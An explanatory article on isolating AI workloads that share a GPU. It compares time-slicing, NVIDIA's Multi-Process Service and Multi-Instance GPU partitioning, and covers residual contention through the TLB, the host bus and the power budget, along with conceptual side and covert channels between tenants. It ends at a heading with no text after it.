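# Multi-Instance GPU partitioning and error-correcting memory as isolation between AI workloads on one machine

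## What does it mean to isolate AI workloads that share a GPU?

Isolating AI workloads that share a graphics processing unit (GPU) means keeping each one from disturbing the others or from reading or corrupting their data. A GPU is a processor that carries out thousands of small calculations at once, and AI developers train and run most of their models on GPUs. Many smaller AI programs need only part of a GPU, so data-center operators often run several on the same one. Those programs may belong to different customers, or to one company that does not want a crash in an experiment to stop a paid service.

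A tenant is a user or workload that shares a machine with others it need not trust. Operators of NVIDIA's data-center cards use two hardware features to isolate tenants that share a GPU. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides one GPU into up to seven instances, each with its own compute units and its own share of the memory system. It first appeared on the A100 card in 2020, and NVIDIA also offers it on the later Hopper, Blackwell and Rubin generations. Error-correcting code (ECC) memory stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can correct flipped bits or at least report them.

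### Why operators share a card

Kubernetes, which many data centers use to assign programs to machines, by default gives a program either a whole GPU or none. NVIDIA's *Maximize AI Infrastructure Throughput by Consolidating Underutilized GPU Workloads* describes speech-recognition and text-to-speech models that may need only about 10 GB of an A100's 40 or 80 GB of memory and often use no more than a tenth of its compute capacity. When MIG was new, NVIDIA (2020) pointed to demonstrations, prototypes and tests of small models, each of which would occupy a full card without MIG.

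In *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026) sampled 319 GPUs in a university cluster every 100 milliseconds and analyzed ten days of data, covering 7,399 jobs. Half of the jobs kept less than 5% of the compute units busy on average, and over 70% used less than a fifth of the GPU memory. Yet the median job requesting a single GPU waited nearly two hours. The standard monitoring tool hides much of the waste because it can show 100% utilization for a job that occupies one of an A100's 108 compute units. The data date from fall 2024, and chemistry and chemical engineering held about 60% of the reserved GPU time, so the exact figures are weak evidence about commercial AI services. A company that keeps its GPUs full with one large model has no reason to share them, because it has no idle capacity to recover.

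### One request, from program to memory

The problems one workload can cause another depend on which parts of the machine they share. A prompt sent to a small language model passes through nearly all of those parts.

The prompt arrives at a host program, which runs on the CPU, the computer's ordinary processor. NVIDIA's *Programming Model* calls the CPU and its memory the host, and the GPU and its memory the device. The host program copies the prompt, now a list of numbers, into GPU memory and then launches kernels, which are functions that run on the GPU and are unrelated to the operating-system kernel.

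The driver is privileged host software that sits between the program and the card and controls the GPU for every workload. It sets up a context for the program, roughly the GPU equivalent of a CPU process, which includes a private range of memory addresses, the program's memory allocations and its other GPU state. It also sets up queues of commands. *Characterization-Guided GPU Fault Resilience in NVIDIA MPS* (Liu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes how a hardware unit on the GPU reads commands from these queues and passes them to the part of the chip that will do the work. Much of the management logic runs as closed firmware on a small processor inside the GPU.

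A GPU's compute units, which NVIDIA calls streaming multiprocessors (SMs), do the work. Each launch runs a kernel as many parallel threads, often millions, grouped into blocks, and each block runs on a single SM. One pass through the model produces one token, which is a word or part of a word, and takes many launches. Spector, Juravsky and colleagues (2025), in *Look Ma, No Bubbles! Designing a Low-Latency Megakernel for Llama-1B*, counted seven launches in each of the 16 layers of a one-billion-parameter model, or a little over a hundred per token. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MPK*, put the number at hundreds to thousands per pass for current serving systems in general. A request is therefore a long sequence of short kernels with small gaps between them, and another workload's kernels can run in those gaps or at the same time.

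Each kernel needs the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, which are stored in GPU memory. Each SM has its own small, fast L1 cache, and all SMs share a larger L2 cache. If the data is in neither cache, the GPU has to read it from memory. The weights of the one-billion-parameter model take up 2.48 GB, far more than the caches hold, so the GPU has to fetch them again for every token. An H100 card can read 3.35 TB per second, which limits it to about 1,350 passes per second (3.35 TB divided by 2.48 GB). Because this limit depends only on memory bandwidth, a neighboring workload that took half the bandwidth would lower it to about 675, even if that workload never ran on any SM that the model was using.

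Every read also involves address translation. Programs use virtual addresses, which the GPU's memory management unit translates into physical locations using tables that the driver maintains. Looking up the tables is slow, so the GPU keeps recent translations in a small cache, the translation lookaside buffer (TLB). *PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) describes a small TLB at each SM, with the memory management unit handling the misses. Translation prevents a program from directly reading another tenant's memory, because the program has no valid address for it. However, workloads may still compete for the TLB's limited space.

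### Three ways to share

Time-slicing lets workloads take turns on the whole GPU. Each process has its own context, and the hardware scheduler rotates among them, so kernels from two processes never run at the same time. Switching between processes adds overhead. In *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* (2026), a molecular-docking program reached 20% occupancy of the streaming multiprocessors (SMs) under time-slicing, compared with 38 to 39% under the two other methods.

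Multi-Process Service (MPS) is NVIDIA software that lets several processes run on one GPU at once without dividing its memory system. It merges the processes, which NVIDIA calls clients, into one shared context. An operator can cap the fraction of the GPU's streaming multiprocessors (SMs) that each client uses. However, according to NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS*, a cap doesn't reserve SMs for a client, and kernels from different clients may still run on the same SM.

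MIG divides the hardware itself. In its *Introduction* to the feature, NVIDIA promises each GPU instance predictable speed even while other instances saturate their own caches and memory. But a busy instance cannot use an idle one's resources. An operator can also run MPS or time-slicing inside a GPU instance.

| | Time-slicing | MPS | MIG, between GPU instances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute units | The whole set, in turns | Common to all clients, with optional caps | A separate set for each |
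| L2 cache and memory bandwidth | The whole, in turns | Common to all clients | A separate share for each |
| Memory addresses | Private to each process | Private to each client since the Volta generation | Private |
| A fatal fault in one workload | No promise of isolation | Normally ends every client on the GPU | NVIDIA promises isolation |
| Idle capacity | Others can use it | Others can use it | Stays idle |

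NVIDIA's documentation seems inconsistent about whether time-slicing isolates workloads. *Time-Slicing GPUs in Kubernetes* states that time-slicing provides no memory or fault isolation, while *Concepts* lists a distinct address space and fault isolation among the properties of every GPU context. Most likely, "memory isolation" in the first document means a reserved amount of memory. A time-sliced process cannot address another process's data, but it can fill the GPU's memory so that the other process's next allocation fails. The inconsistency about faults is harder to explain, and a cautious operator would assume that time-slicing provides no fault isolation.

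### Four things that "isolated" can mean

Much confusion about GPU sharing comes from using the word "isolation" for four different properties. A sharing mode can provide one of these properties without providing another.

Steady speed means that a workload runs about as fast with neighbors as without. *Mosaic* (2026), a study of a scheduler for shared GPUs, used a baseline that ran a high-priority job and a background job on one GPU with no control over how they mixed. For several workloads, the high-priority job's 99th-percentile latency, the time within which 99 of 100 requests finish, grew more than tenfold. Splitting the SMs between two jobs does not by itself prevent slowdowns. *PairSight* (2026) measured jobs that ran on separate sets of SMs and still slowed each other, and it models the slowdown as competition for the L2 cache and the path to memory. One job can also slow down much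 more than the other.

Fault containment means that when one workload crashes, the others keep running. MPS normally doesn't provide this. All clients share one context, so a fatal fault in any of them brings the context down. An ordinary bug, such as reading past the end of an array, is enough to cause this. A fault can also affect clients on a different GPU. In an example from NVIDIA, client A runs on GPU 0, client B on GPUs 0 and 1, and client C on GPU 1. A fault in A forces C to exit, even though they don't share a GPU, because B shares a GPU with each of them.

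Engineers have narrowed this gap in 2026. Liu and colleagues modified the open part of the driver so that it catches faulty memory accesses and stops only the client at fault. They cite a study of more than 2.1 million hours of H100 operation in which faults of that class made up 94% of the total. According to NVIDIA's *Common Tasks*, from driver version r610 an operator can also give each MPS client exclusive SMs, which confines the faults that arise on them. NVIDIA calls this isolation partial, and a client can no longer use other clients' idle SMs.

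Confidentiality means that one tenant learns nothing about another's data or activity. Private addresses stop tenants from reading each other's data directly, but some information can still leak. Nazaraliyev and colleagues placed a spy program and a language model in separate GPU instances on a GH200, an NVIDIA module that joins a CPU and a GPU. The spy program estimated the length of the text the model was processing, with an average error of 4.6 tokens, but did not recover the text itself. NVIDIA told the researchers that it does not consider this a security issue, partly because the signal is coarse. A prompt's length is not very sensitive for most users, but the leak means that separate instances on that machine did not provide strict confidentiality.

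Integrity means that one tenant cannot change another's data or results. For example, on GPUs older than NVIDIA's Volta generation of 2017, all MPS clients shared one range of virtual addresses, and another edition of NVIDIA's *When to Use MPS* warns that an out-of-range write could alter a different process's memory without triggering an error. This is the hardest of the four failures to notice, because the victim keeps running and produces wrong answers. ECC would not have helped, because the memory hardware handles a stray write like any other and stores check bits that match the wrong value. Volta and later cards prevent this by giving each client its own addresses.

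### Side channels and covert channels

Steady speed and confidentiality are linked because if a neighbor's activity changes how fast a program runs, the program can time itself and learn something about the neighbor.

When two tenants share a cache, one can learn about the other through a side channel, which is an unintended signal such as timing. The first tenant fills part of the cache with its own data, waits a moment, then times how long it takes to read the data back. Reads are fast if the data is still in the cache and slow if it was pushed out to memory, in which case the second tenant was probably using that part of the cache. Thousands of these measurements give a rough trace of when the second tenant worked and how hard. Different models and inputs leave different traces, and the first tenant can learn to tell them apart by recording known workloads beforehand. The attack doesn't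 depend on a mistake by the second tenant, who may not notice it.

A covert channel uses the same physical effect, but the sender leaks the data deliberately. The sender is conventionally called the trojan and the receiver the spy (Wang and Oswald, 2024, *Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems*). Suppose a trojan has access to secret data but no permission to send it anywhere. The trojan and the spy follow the same schedule of short time slots. In each slot, the trojan accesses the cache heavily to send a 1 or leaves it alone to send a 0, and the spy infers the bit from how long its own reads take. *Dissecting the GPU Load/Store Unit and Exposing Its Security Risks* (2026) demonstrates a covert channel on V100, A100 and H100 cards in which the two processes competed for circuits inside a single SM and used a shared clock to time the slots. Separate GPU instances have separate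 SMs, so this channel cannot cross between them, but a channel through hardware that the instances still share could.

Covert channels are easier to build than side channels because the sender can deliberately make its signal strong and regular, while a spy on a side channel must rely on whatever the victim emits. A demonstrated covert channel therefore proves that a shared resource carries information, but not that an outsider can extract anything useful from a workload that isn't cooperating.

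### The usual attacker

Security results are hard to interpret without a threat model, which states what the attacker can do. Most work on shared GPUs assumes the attacker is an unprivileged tenant who can write and run GPU code, allocate memory up to a limit and measure time precisely. The tenant has no administrator rights, cannot alter the driver and has no physical access to the machine. In Nazaraliyev and colleagues' threat model, each tenant has its own container and GPU instance. Containers separate programs but share one operating-system kernel, and here they also share one driver.

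Two assumptions in this model favor the attacker. The first is that the attacker already shares a card with the victim. In a large cloud, this takes luck or effort, though earlier research has demonstrated practical ways to do it. The second is that the attacker can prepare on other machines. Nazaraliyev and colleagues used machines where they could install a modified driver to work out how the GH200 behaves, and the attack itself then needed no special privileges.

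A customer who only sends prompts to a model that someone else operates cannot choose the kernels or place precise timers on the GPU, so most of the published attacks would not work from that position. A customer who rents a GPU instance, or a program that may write and execute GPU code, has all the access the threat model assumes. The threat model also treats the operator, the driver and the chip maker as trustworthy. Confidential computing assumes a stronger attacker and uses hardware encryption and attestation to protect a workload even from the machine's operator.

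## What does Multi-Instance GPU divide, and what does it leave shared?

MIG splits a GPU's compute units and its memory system separately. On an A100, it creates seven compute slices and eight memory slices, which an administrator combines into instances. NVIDIA defines a compute slice as roughly one seventh of the compute units (SMs) available in MIG mode. A memory slice is roughly one eighth of the GPU's memory, together with the memory controllers and cache that serve it, so it also includes a share of the bandwidth.

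### Slices, instances and profile names

An administrator creates a GPU instance by choosing a profile, a fixed combination of compute and memory slices that the driver offers. The profile's name gives the number of compute slices and the memory in gigabytes. A 3g.20gb instance on a 40 GB A100 has three compute slices and 20 GB of memory, and the same share of an 80 GB A100 is a 3g.40gb instance. The main profiles on a 40 GB A100 are below, with the SM counts and memory sizes from NVIDIA's *Getting Started with MIG*.

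| Profile | Compute slices | SMs | Memory slices | Usable memory (GiB) | Most that fit on one card |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1g.5gb | 1 | 14 | 1 | 4.75 | 7 |
| 1g.10gb | 1 | 14 | 2 | 9.62 | 4 |
| 2g.10gb | 2 | 28 | 2 | 9.62 | 3 |
| 3g.20gb | 3 | 42 | 4 | 19.50 | 2 |
| 4g.20gb | 4 | 56 | 4 | 19.50 | 1 |
| 7g.40gb | 7 | 98 | 8 | 39.25 | 1 |

Two entries in NVIDIA's current guide don't fit these figures and are probably mistakes. NVIDIA writes "4g.5gb" for an instance with four 5 GB memory slices, but the name should be 4g.20gb. It also lists 1g.10gb with one eighth of the memory, although the driver reports 9.62 GiB for that profile, which is about a quarter. NVIDIA's *Supported MIG Profiles* lists a quarter for the equivalent H100 profile.

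### One A100 divided among three teams

Suppose three teams share a 40 GB A100. One needs a 3g.20gb instance, and the other two each need a 2g.10gb instance. Together, these instances use 3 + 2 + 2 = 7 compute slices and 4 + 2 + 2 = 8 memory slices, which are all the slices on the GPU.

This split still leaves some of the card idle. The three instances have 42 + 28 + 28 = 98 SMs, but the A100 has 108. MIG mode itself leaves the other ten, about 9%, unused, so even a 7g.40gb instance that covers the whole card has only 98 SMs. The three instances have 38.74 GiB of usable memory in total, half a GiB less than one full-size instance. The A100 also has five video decoders, a JPEG decoder and a unit that tracks motion between video frames, but the three instances receive only four of the video decoders and neither of the other two units.

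The memory slices also limit how fast each team can run a model. According to NVIDIA, the 40 GB A100 can read 1,555 GB per second and has 40 MB of L2 cache. If every memory slice provides an equal share, the 3g.20gb instance gets about 778 GB per second and 20 MB of cache, and each 2g.10gb instance gets half of that. At these bandwidths, the one-billion-parameter model with 2.48 GB of weights could run at most about 314 passes per second in the larger instance, 157 in a smaller one, and 627 on the undivided card.

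Whether all three instances fit depends on where the driver puts them. If the memory slices are numbered from 0 to 7, a 3g.20gb instance can start only at 0 or 4, and a 2g.10gb instance only at 0, 2 or 4. If the large instance starts at 4, the small ones fit at 0 and 2. If it starts at 0, one small instance fits at 4, but the other can't start at 6, even though two compute slices and two memory slices remain free. The third team would have to accept a 1g.10gb instance at 6, which would leave another 14 SMs idle.

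When an administrator requests a mix of profiles, the driver chooses their positions. NVIDIA warns that, because of a known issue, the administrator has to name the 3g.20gb profile first. In its example, a request that began with smaller profiles failed for lack of resources. Creating and destroying instances over time can also leave free slices in positions the next instance can't use.

Other layouts leave different resources unused. Two 3g.20gb instances use all the memory but only six compute slices, which leaves 24 of the 108 SMs idle. Seven 1g.5gb instances use all the compute slices but leave 5 GB of memory unassigned. SM counts also differ between cards in ways the fractions don't predict. In one of NVIDIA's examples, an 80 GB H100 has two 3g.40gb instances with 60 SMs each, or 20 per compute slice.

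A small instance can still do more work than its size suggests. When NVIDIA ran BERT Large, an older language model, one request at a time, a one-slice instance of an A100 processed about 150 sentences per second and the undivided card about 247. The instance had 13% of the card's SMs but reached 60% of its speed, because a single request to a model of that size can't use the card's full capacity.

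### Compute instances isolate less

A GPU instance can't run programs until the administrator creates at least one compute instance inside it. Usually a single compute instance takes all of the GPU instance's compute slices, and people use the short profile name. But an administrator could also divide the 3g.20gb instance into three compute instances, each with its own 14 SMs. These are named 1c.3g.20gb, where "1c" means one of the parent's three compute slices.

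Those three compute instances share the parent's 20 GB of memory, its L2 cache and bandwidth, its video decoders and its copy engines, which move data in and out of GPU memory. One program can therefore fill the memory or slow the others, as on an undivided card.

NVIDIA explains the difference with the A30, a smaller card that can have up to four GPU instances. Four GPU instances can run four programs at once, and so can two GPU instances with two compute instances each. But only GPU instances have separate memory, so NVIDIA advises giving each user a GPU instance. Programs in different compute instances within the same GPU instance can also share GPU memory buffers through NVIDIA's CUDA IPC, which doesn't work between GPU instances. Compute instances are useful for dividing one team's work, but they are a weak boundary between tenants that don't trust each other.

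### What belongs to one GPU instance

NVIDIA's promise of steady speed rests on four parts of the path between the SMs and memory. According to NVIDIA, each GPU instance has exclusive use of its share of the following:

- crossbar ports, which connect the SMs to the L2 cache through a switch on the chip;
- L2 cache banks, the sections that make up the cache;
- memory controllers, which schedule reads and writes to the memory chips;
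- DRAM address buses, the wires that carry addresses to those chips.

If a program reads far more data than its instance's cache can hold, it pushes out only that instance's data, and its backlog of reads builds up at that instance's own memory controllers. This isolation is the main advantage over MPS.

The design needed new hardware. NVIDIA's Volta chip already grouped its SMs into six larger clusters. The Next Platform explains that the A100's chip gives each cluster its own path through the caches and into the memory controllers, which Volta did not.

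NVIDIA's claim on its product page is broader: it calls each instance "fully isolated" with its own memory, cache and compute cores. The list of four parts is a better guide to what the hardware separates. For example, the list doesn't include address translation, and instances share a last-level TLB.

### What the whole card or host still shares

All the instances on a card share its power and temperature limits. NVIDIA's sample output for a divided H100 lists memory and SMs separately for each instance, but shows only one temperature, one performance state and one power reading, 141 watts against a limit of 700. A GPU lowers its clock speed when it reaches its power or temperature limit, so a demanding program in one instance can keep programs in the others from running at full speed.

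The instances also share the card's one bus to the host. Each has its own copy engines, but all their transfers to and from the computer's main memory use that bus.

When tenants run in containers on one host, all MIG instances share the same driver. That driver sets up the partitions and handles commands from every tenant, so a bug in it could affect all of them, however well the hardware separates their memory traffic. The tenants usually share the host's processors and main memory too.

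Resetting the GPU removes every instance on the card, and the administrator has to create them again. If one tenant's problem can be fixed only by a reset, all the other tenants lose their running work too. NVIDIA's promise of fault isolation therefore matters most for faults that the driver can clear without a reset.

### Who creates instances, and how tenants receive them

Tenants normally cannot choose how a card is divided. According to NVIDIA's *Deployment Considerations*, switching MIG mode on or off requires a Linux administrator privilege. Creating and destroying instances also requires administrator rights by default, but the administrator can delegate that task to another user.

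According to NVIDIA's *Device Nodes and Capabilities*, the permission to create and destroy instances covers every MIG-capable GPU on the host. A container with this permission also needs access to every instance that could ever exist on those GPUs, because otherwise it couldn't use the ones it creates. A tenant with these permissions could run programs in another tenant's instance, so an operator should reserve them for its own management software.

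To run a program, a process needs permission for a GPU instance and for a compute instance inside it. Linux can enforce this with control groups, or cgroups, which limit the devices that a group of processes may open. An older method relied on ordinary file permissions. In NVIDIA's example of that method, every user on the host could read the files that granted access to the instances, so the default permissions would not have stopped one user from running a program in another user's instance. Besides dividing the card, the operator has to configure who can use each instance.

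The operator specifies an instance's identifier when starting a container, and NVIDIA's container software makes only that instance visible inside the container. Kubernetes can do the same across many machines. Its newer NVIDIA driver plug-in has a mode that creates instances on demand, while in the older static mode an administrator has to create them before the plug-in starts. Kubernetes' *MIG (Multi-Instance GPU)* recommends MPS for running several containers in one instance, because the plug-in's time-slicing setting has no effect on MIG devices.

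Virtual machines can receive instances in two ways. With passthrough, the host gives the entire card to one virtual machine, which can then divide it for its own users. With NVIDIA's vGPU software, the host's administrator divides the card and gives each virtual machine an instance. NVIDIA has since added a mode, starting with the RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell Server Edition, in which several virtual machines take turns using one instance. Hardware partitions separate those machines from the other instances, but not from each other.

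Operators can change the layout while the card is in use, but only with idle slices. They can destroy an unused instance and create another in its place without affecting the rest. NVIDIA suggests running seven small instances for light work during the day and one large instance for training at night. Switching MIG mode on is more disruptive. It requires a reset on A100 and A30 cards, though not on cards from the Hopper generation onward. Even so, NVIDIA's *MIG on DGX Station* (2026) tells users of the newer GB300 to stop every program on the GPU first.

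Reboots are a further risk for an unattended machine. An A100 keeps MIG mode on after a reboot but loses its instances, while a Hopper or later card loses both and restarts as one undivided GPU. An NVIDIA tool can restore the layout at startup, and an operator who relies on MIG for isolation should make sure the tool has run before any tenant's program starts.

### Features that programs lose

The most important capability that AI work loses under MIG is direct communication between GPUs. Models too large for one card run on several, which constantly exchange intermediate results. Programs usually do this with NCCL, NVIDIA's library for communication among GPUs, which NVIDIA doesn't support with MIG. MIG is therefore for work that fits inside one instance, and AWS tells customers to use whole GPUs when they split a model across cards.

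The current edition of NVIDIA's guide allows direct transfers between MIG instances on the same card, starting with driver version R570, but not between cards. An earlier edition (NVIDIA, 2024) ruled out all direct transfers between GPUs in MIG mode. The change probably doesn't weaken the isolation between tenants, because CUDA IPC still doesn't work between GPU instances, so two separate programs can't use it to share a buffer. It most likely helps a single program that has permission to use two instances.

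Some other limits matter less for isolation:

- Most cards lose graphics functions in MIG mode. Certain profiles on the RTX PRO Blackwell cards keep them.
- The limit of 48 MPS clients shrinks in proportion to the size of the compute instance.
- On A100 and A30 cards, NVIDIA's standard command-line tool shows no utilization figure for an instance, so operators need a separate monitoring program.

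Debuggers and memory checkers still work, and so do direct transfers between an instance and a network card.

### From the A100 to Blackwell

The basic design has changed little since 2020, and the largest data-center cards can still be divided into at most seven instances. NVIDIA has mostly moved more of the card's supporting hardware into the partitions and made each partition larger.

On the A100, all instances shared one set of performance monitors, the counters developers use to find out why a program is slow, so only one user at a time could run a profiling session. The ordinary 1g.5gb instance also had no video decoder. With the H100 in 2022, NVIDIA gave every instance its own performance monitors and video and JPEG decoders. Each instance had about three times the compute capacity of its A100 counterpart and nearly twice the bandwidth. The H100 also introduced confidential computing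 for individual instances.

The smallest instance grew again with Blackwell. On a B200 it has about 23 GB of memory and two copy engines instead of one. On a GB300 it has about 35 GB, nearly as much as the entire first A100. The extra memory helps with larger models, but a speech model that needs 10 GB would leave most of a GB300's smallest instance empty. To fill that space, an operator has to put several programs in the same instance, where they share memory and bandwidth again.

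Blackwell also brought MIG to workstation cards. All the earlier MIG cards use HBM, the stacked memory found in most data-center GPUs. The RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell instead uses GDDR7, a version of the memory found in workstation and consumer cards. Wccftech's *NVIDIA Delivers Promise of Neural Rendering Gaming With Blackwell RTX Demos* reports that the card can be split into four 24 GB instances, which NVIDIA demonstrated by running four copies of a video game at once. Research on faults or attacks in GDDR memory can therefore apply to a card with MIG, which was not true of the A100 or H100.

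The table combines the cards in NVIDIA's *Supported GPUs* with the B300 and GB300, which that list omits although NVIDIA documents MIG on both.

| Cards | Generation | Memory type | Memory per GPU | Most instances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A30 | Ampere | HBM | 24 GB | 4 |
| A100 | Ampere | HBM | 40 or 80 GB | 7 |
| H100, including the GPU in the GH200 | Hopper | HBM | 80, 94 or 96 GB | 7 |
| H20 | Hopper | HBM | 96 GB | 7 |
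| H200 | Hopper | HBM | 141 GB | 7 |
| B200, GB200 | Blackwell | HBM | 180 or 186 GB | 7 |
| B300, GB300 | Blackwell | HBM | about 270 to 280 GB | 7 |
| RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell | Blackwell | GDDR7 | 96 GB | 4 |
| RTX PRO 5000 Blackwell | Blackwell | GDDR7 | 48 GB | 2 |
| RTX PRO 4500 Blackwell | Blackwell | GDDR7 | 32 GB | 2 |
| Thor (integrated GPU) | Blackwell | Shared with the CPU | No separate GPU memory | 2 |

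The maximum of two instances for the RTX PRO 5000 is uncertain, because NVIDIA lists a quarter-size profile for that card and allows three instances of it. An administrator can resolve this by querying the driver for the profiles the card offers.

### AMD's version on the MI300X

An administrator can also divide AMD's MI300X, a data-center GPU with 192 GB of HBM. It contains eight compute chips with 38 compute units each, and can appear to software as one, two, four or eight GPUs. With eight, each chip can run a different program. A separate setting either spreads all data across the whole 192 GB or divides the memory into four regions of 48 GB. When the card has eight compute partitions and four memory regions, two partitions share each region. Two tenants in the same region then have separate compute units but share memory, much like two compute instances inside one of NVIDIA's GPU instances.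 An operator who wants to give each tenant its own region can create at most four partitions. Even then, the regions mainly keep data close to the chips that use it, and a program with access to several partitions can still reach memory in other regions.

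## Does partitioning stop workloads from slowing each other down?

Partitioning prevents most slowdowns between workloads. A program in its own GPU instance usually keeps its speed when another instance starts work, while MPS and time-slicing protect it much less. The remaining slowdowns come mainly from the last-level TLB, the bus to the host and the card's power budget, which the instances still share.

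An instance also has fewer SMs and less bandwidth than the whole card, so a program may run slower in it even when the other instances are idle. A fair test of isolation compares the program's speed in the same instance with and without a workload running in another.

### Inference beside a neighbor

In *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems*, Martín, Flich and Hernández (2026) tested whether one workload slows another on a 40 GB A100, using six image-recognition models. They first found the highest rate at which each model, running alone, finished every inference on time. They then ran one copy at that rate, gradually raised the rate of a second copy on the same GPU, and counted how often the first missed its deadline. In the MIG runs, each copy had its own 3g.20gb instance.

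With a medium-sized model, time-slicing caused the most missed deadlines, MPS caused fewer and MIG almost none. With the largest models, some misses appeared even under MIG once the second copy ran fast. The smallest models rarely missed a deadline under any method. However, some models had to run at a lower rate in the smaller MIG instance. ViT-B/16, for example, ran 76 inferences per second there and 95 on the whole card.

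Inference slows down more beside a training job than beside another inference job. *Tally* (2024) found that sharing a GPU with training raised an inference job's 99th-percentile latency by an average of 252% under time-slicing and 345% under MPS, compared with running the same job alone. MPS did worse than time-slicing here, although it did better in Martín and colleagues' test, probably because a training job keeps the SMs busy almost constantly, while a second inference job leaves gaps.

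Much of the delay under MPS comes from the order in which kernels run. *LithOS* (2025), an experimental scheduler, cut the worst-case latency of inference jobs sharing a GPU to one-thirteenth of the MPS level. But scheduling and separate SMs don't remove competition for memory. *Mosaic* reports that a matrix kernel on an RTX 3090, a consumer card, took between 2% and 115% longer depending on which other kernel ran beside it on separate SMs. MIG's separate caches and memory controllers address this kind of slowdown.

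The choice between MIG and MPS matters less when the load is light. *MIGPerf* (2023) found almost the same average latency under both when a model handled few inputs at a time. For large batches and large models, MIG had much lower worst-case latency than MPS.

### Competition for address translations

An A100 keeps recent address translations in three levels of TLB. MIG divides the first two levels along with the SMs, but all instances share the third. Li, Wang and colleagues (2024) saw programs in separate instances of a real A100 slow each other down, and then studied the third-level TLB in a simulator (*Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design*).

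They found that the TLB wastes much of its space. Each of its 1,024 entries covers a 1 MB range of addresses and has 16 sub-entries, one for each 64 KB page in that range. A program that reads memory in order fills all 16. A program that jumps between distant addresses may fill only one, and no other range can use the remaining 15. When the TLB needs room for a new range, it discards the least recently used entry along with all its sub-entries.

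A busy neighboring program makes the TLB discard entries sooner, before a program has filled them. One matrix program had no entries discarded when it ran alone, but when it ran with two other demanding programs, 73% of its discarded entries were less than half full. Those three programs lost 48% of their performance on average, while three programs that rarely needed the shared TLB lost almost none.

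Li and colleagues' redesign, STAR, lets two address ranges share an entry:

1. When a new range arrives and no entry is free, STAR looks for an entry that holds only one range and has fewer than eight sub-entries in use.
2. It assigns eight sub-entries to each range. A range has 16 pages, so two pages now compete for each sub-entry, and an extra bit records which of them is there.
3. If the pages already stored are consecutive, each range gets one half of the entry. If there are gaps between them, the two ranges get alternate sub-entries.
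4. If one range fills its eight sub-entries and needs more, STAR evicts the other range and gives back the whole entry.

In simulation, this made programs 30.2% faster on average across nine mixes of three programs, and it enlarged the TLB by only 1.4%. The gain was 12% to 15% with four to six programs.

STAR reduces the competition but doesn't isolate the instances, because they still share the TLB. Li and colleagues also simulated giving each instance a fixed share of the TLB. Average performance fell by 7.9%, since a demanding program could no longer use space that its neighbors didn't need. An operator who cares more about steady speed than throughput might still prefer the fixed split, which would also remove one possible source of leaked information.

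The simulated slowdowns probably overstate the problem for most AI work. The worst-affected programs had about 200 second-level TLB misses per thousand instructions, while the convolution program, which is closer to a neural network, had about two. The simulation also used 64 KB pages, so the whole third-level TLB covered 1 GB of memory. With the 2 MB pages these GPUs support, it would cover 32 GB.

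### Competition for the bus

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *PCIe Bandwidth-Aware Scheduling for Multi-Instance GPUs*, had up to three instances of a 40 GB A100 copy data from the host at once. One instance alone copied 21.1 GB per second, two copied 13.2 each, and three copied 8.7 each. Instance size made no difference, so a tenant with half the card's memory could get only a third of the PCIe bandwidth.

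Sharing the bus between host memory and the GPU hardly affects a model whose weights stay in GPU memory, because prompts and answers are small, but it matters much more when the weights don't fit. Tang and colleagues ran copies of a small language model, Bloom-560m, keeping the weights in host memory and fetching them layer by layer. Each copy used about 30% of the bus, and inference slowed noticeably once more than four copies were running.

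The GH200's much faster link between CPU and GPU doesn't remove the problem. *Taming GPU Underutilization* found that a program in the smallest instance could saturate the link. A kernel in a one-slice instance wrote directly to host memory at about 340 GB per second, as fast as one in the largest instance. Ordinary copies from the small instance reached only about 40 GB per second because they went through its own copy engine. Dividing the copy engines therefore limits copies but not direct writes.

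*Predictable LLM Serving on GPU Clusters* (Darzi, Bharadwaj and Balija, 2025) measured an inference service on A100s with fixed MIG partitions while another workload continually moved large files between the host and the GPU and a third trained a model. The service's 99th-percentile latency was 20.0 ms, and 16.4% of its requests missed a 15 ms target. With a seven-billion-parameter language model, the 99th-percentile wait for the first token was 232 ms, against a target of 200 ms.

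When Darzi and colleagues moved the first service away from busy bus connections and changed nothing else, its 99th-percentile latency fell to 17.8 ms, so the bus probably caused part of the delay. They don't give the service's latency without neighbors, so it isn't clear how much of the 20 ms was due to interference.

Starting and stopping programs can cause delays too. In *Managing Multi Instance GPUs for High Throughput and Energy Savings* (2025), kernels ran about as fast with seven busy instances as without sharing, but programs spent noticeably more time allocating and freeing GPU memory. A likely cause is that all those requests go through the same driver.

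### Competition for power

All instances share the card's power limit, so reaching it can slow all of them at once. *Taming GPU Underutilization via Static Partitioning and Fine-grained CPU Offloading* shows this on an H100 with a 700 W limit. One training run of GPT-2, a small language model, drew 500 to 650 W on the undivided card. Seven runs in separate instances together exceeded 700 W, and the card repeatedly lowered its clock speed.

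Partitioning can also reduce power use. A quantum-computing simulation running alone on the undivided card reached the power limit, and the clock fell about 8%, from 1,980 to 1,815 MHz. That reduction is small compared with the delays that MPS can cause. Seven copies in separate instances peaked at 670 W, because each was limited to its own share of the memory bandwidth.

NVIDIA found a larger benefit on a Blackwell GPU, which consists of two chips. NVIDIA ran a particle-physics calculation in two instances, one on each chip, so that less data crossed between them. With power limited to 400 W, the calculation ran up to 2.25 times as fast as on the undivided GPU. At higher power limits, some versions ran slightly slower because the instances had to exchange results over a slower route.

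Small devices have tighter power limits. Martín and colleagues ran two models on separate SMs of a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board for robots and cameras that doesn't support MIG. As the board approached its 20 W limit, the GPU's clock fell to about half its maximum, and the models missed deadlines. Far fewer inferences were late on a larger board with a 50 W limit and a fixed clock speed, where each model had the same number of SMs as before. The larger board also had more memory bandwidth, which may have helped.

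Operators can't easily tell which tenant is using the power, since the card has only one power reading for all instances. *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (2025) estimates each instance's share from how heavily that instance uses its hardware. Such an estimate could help operators bill tenants or decide which workloads to run together, but it doesn't stop one tenant from slowing the others.

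### The cost of fixed partitions

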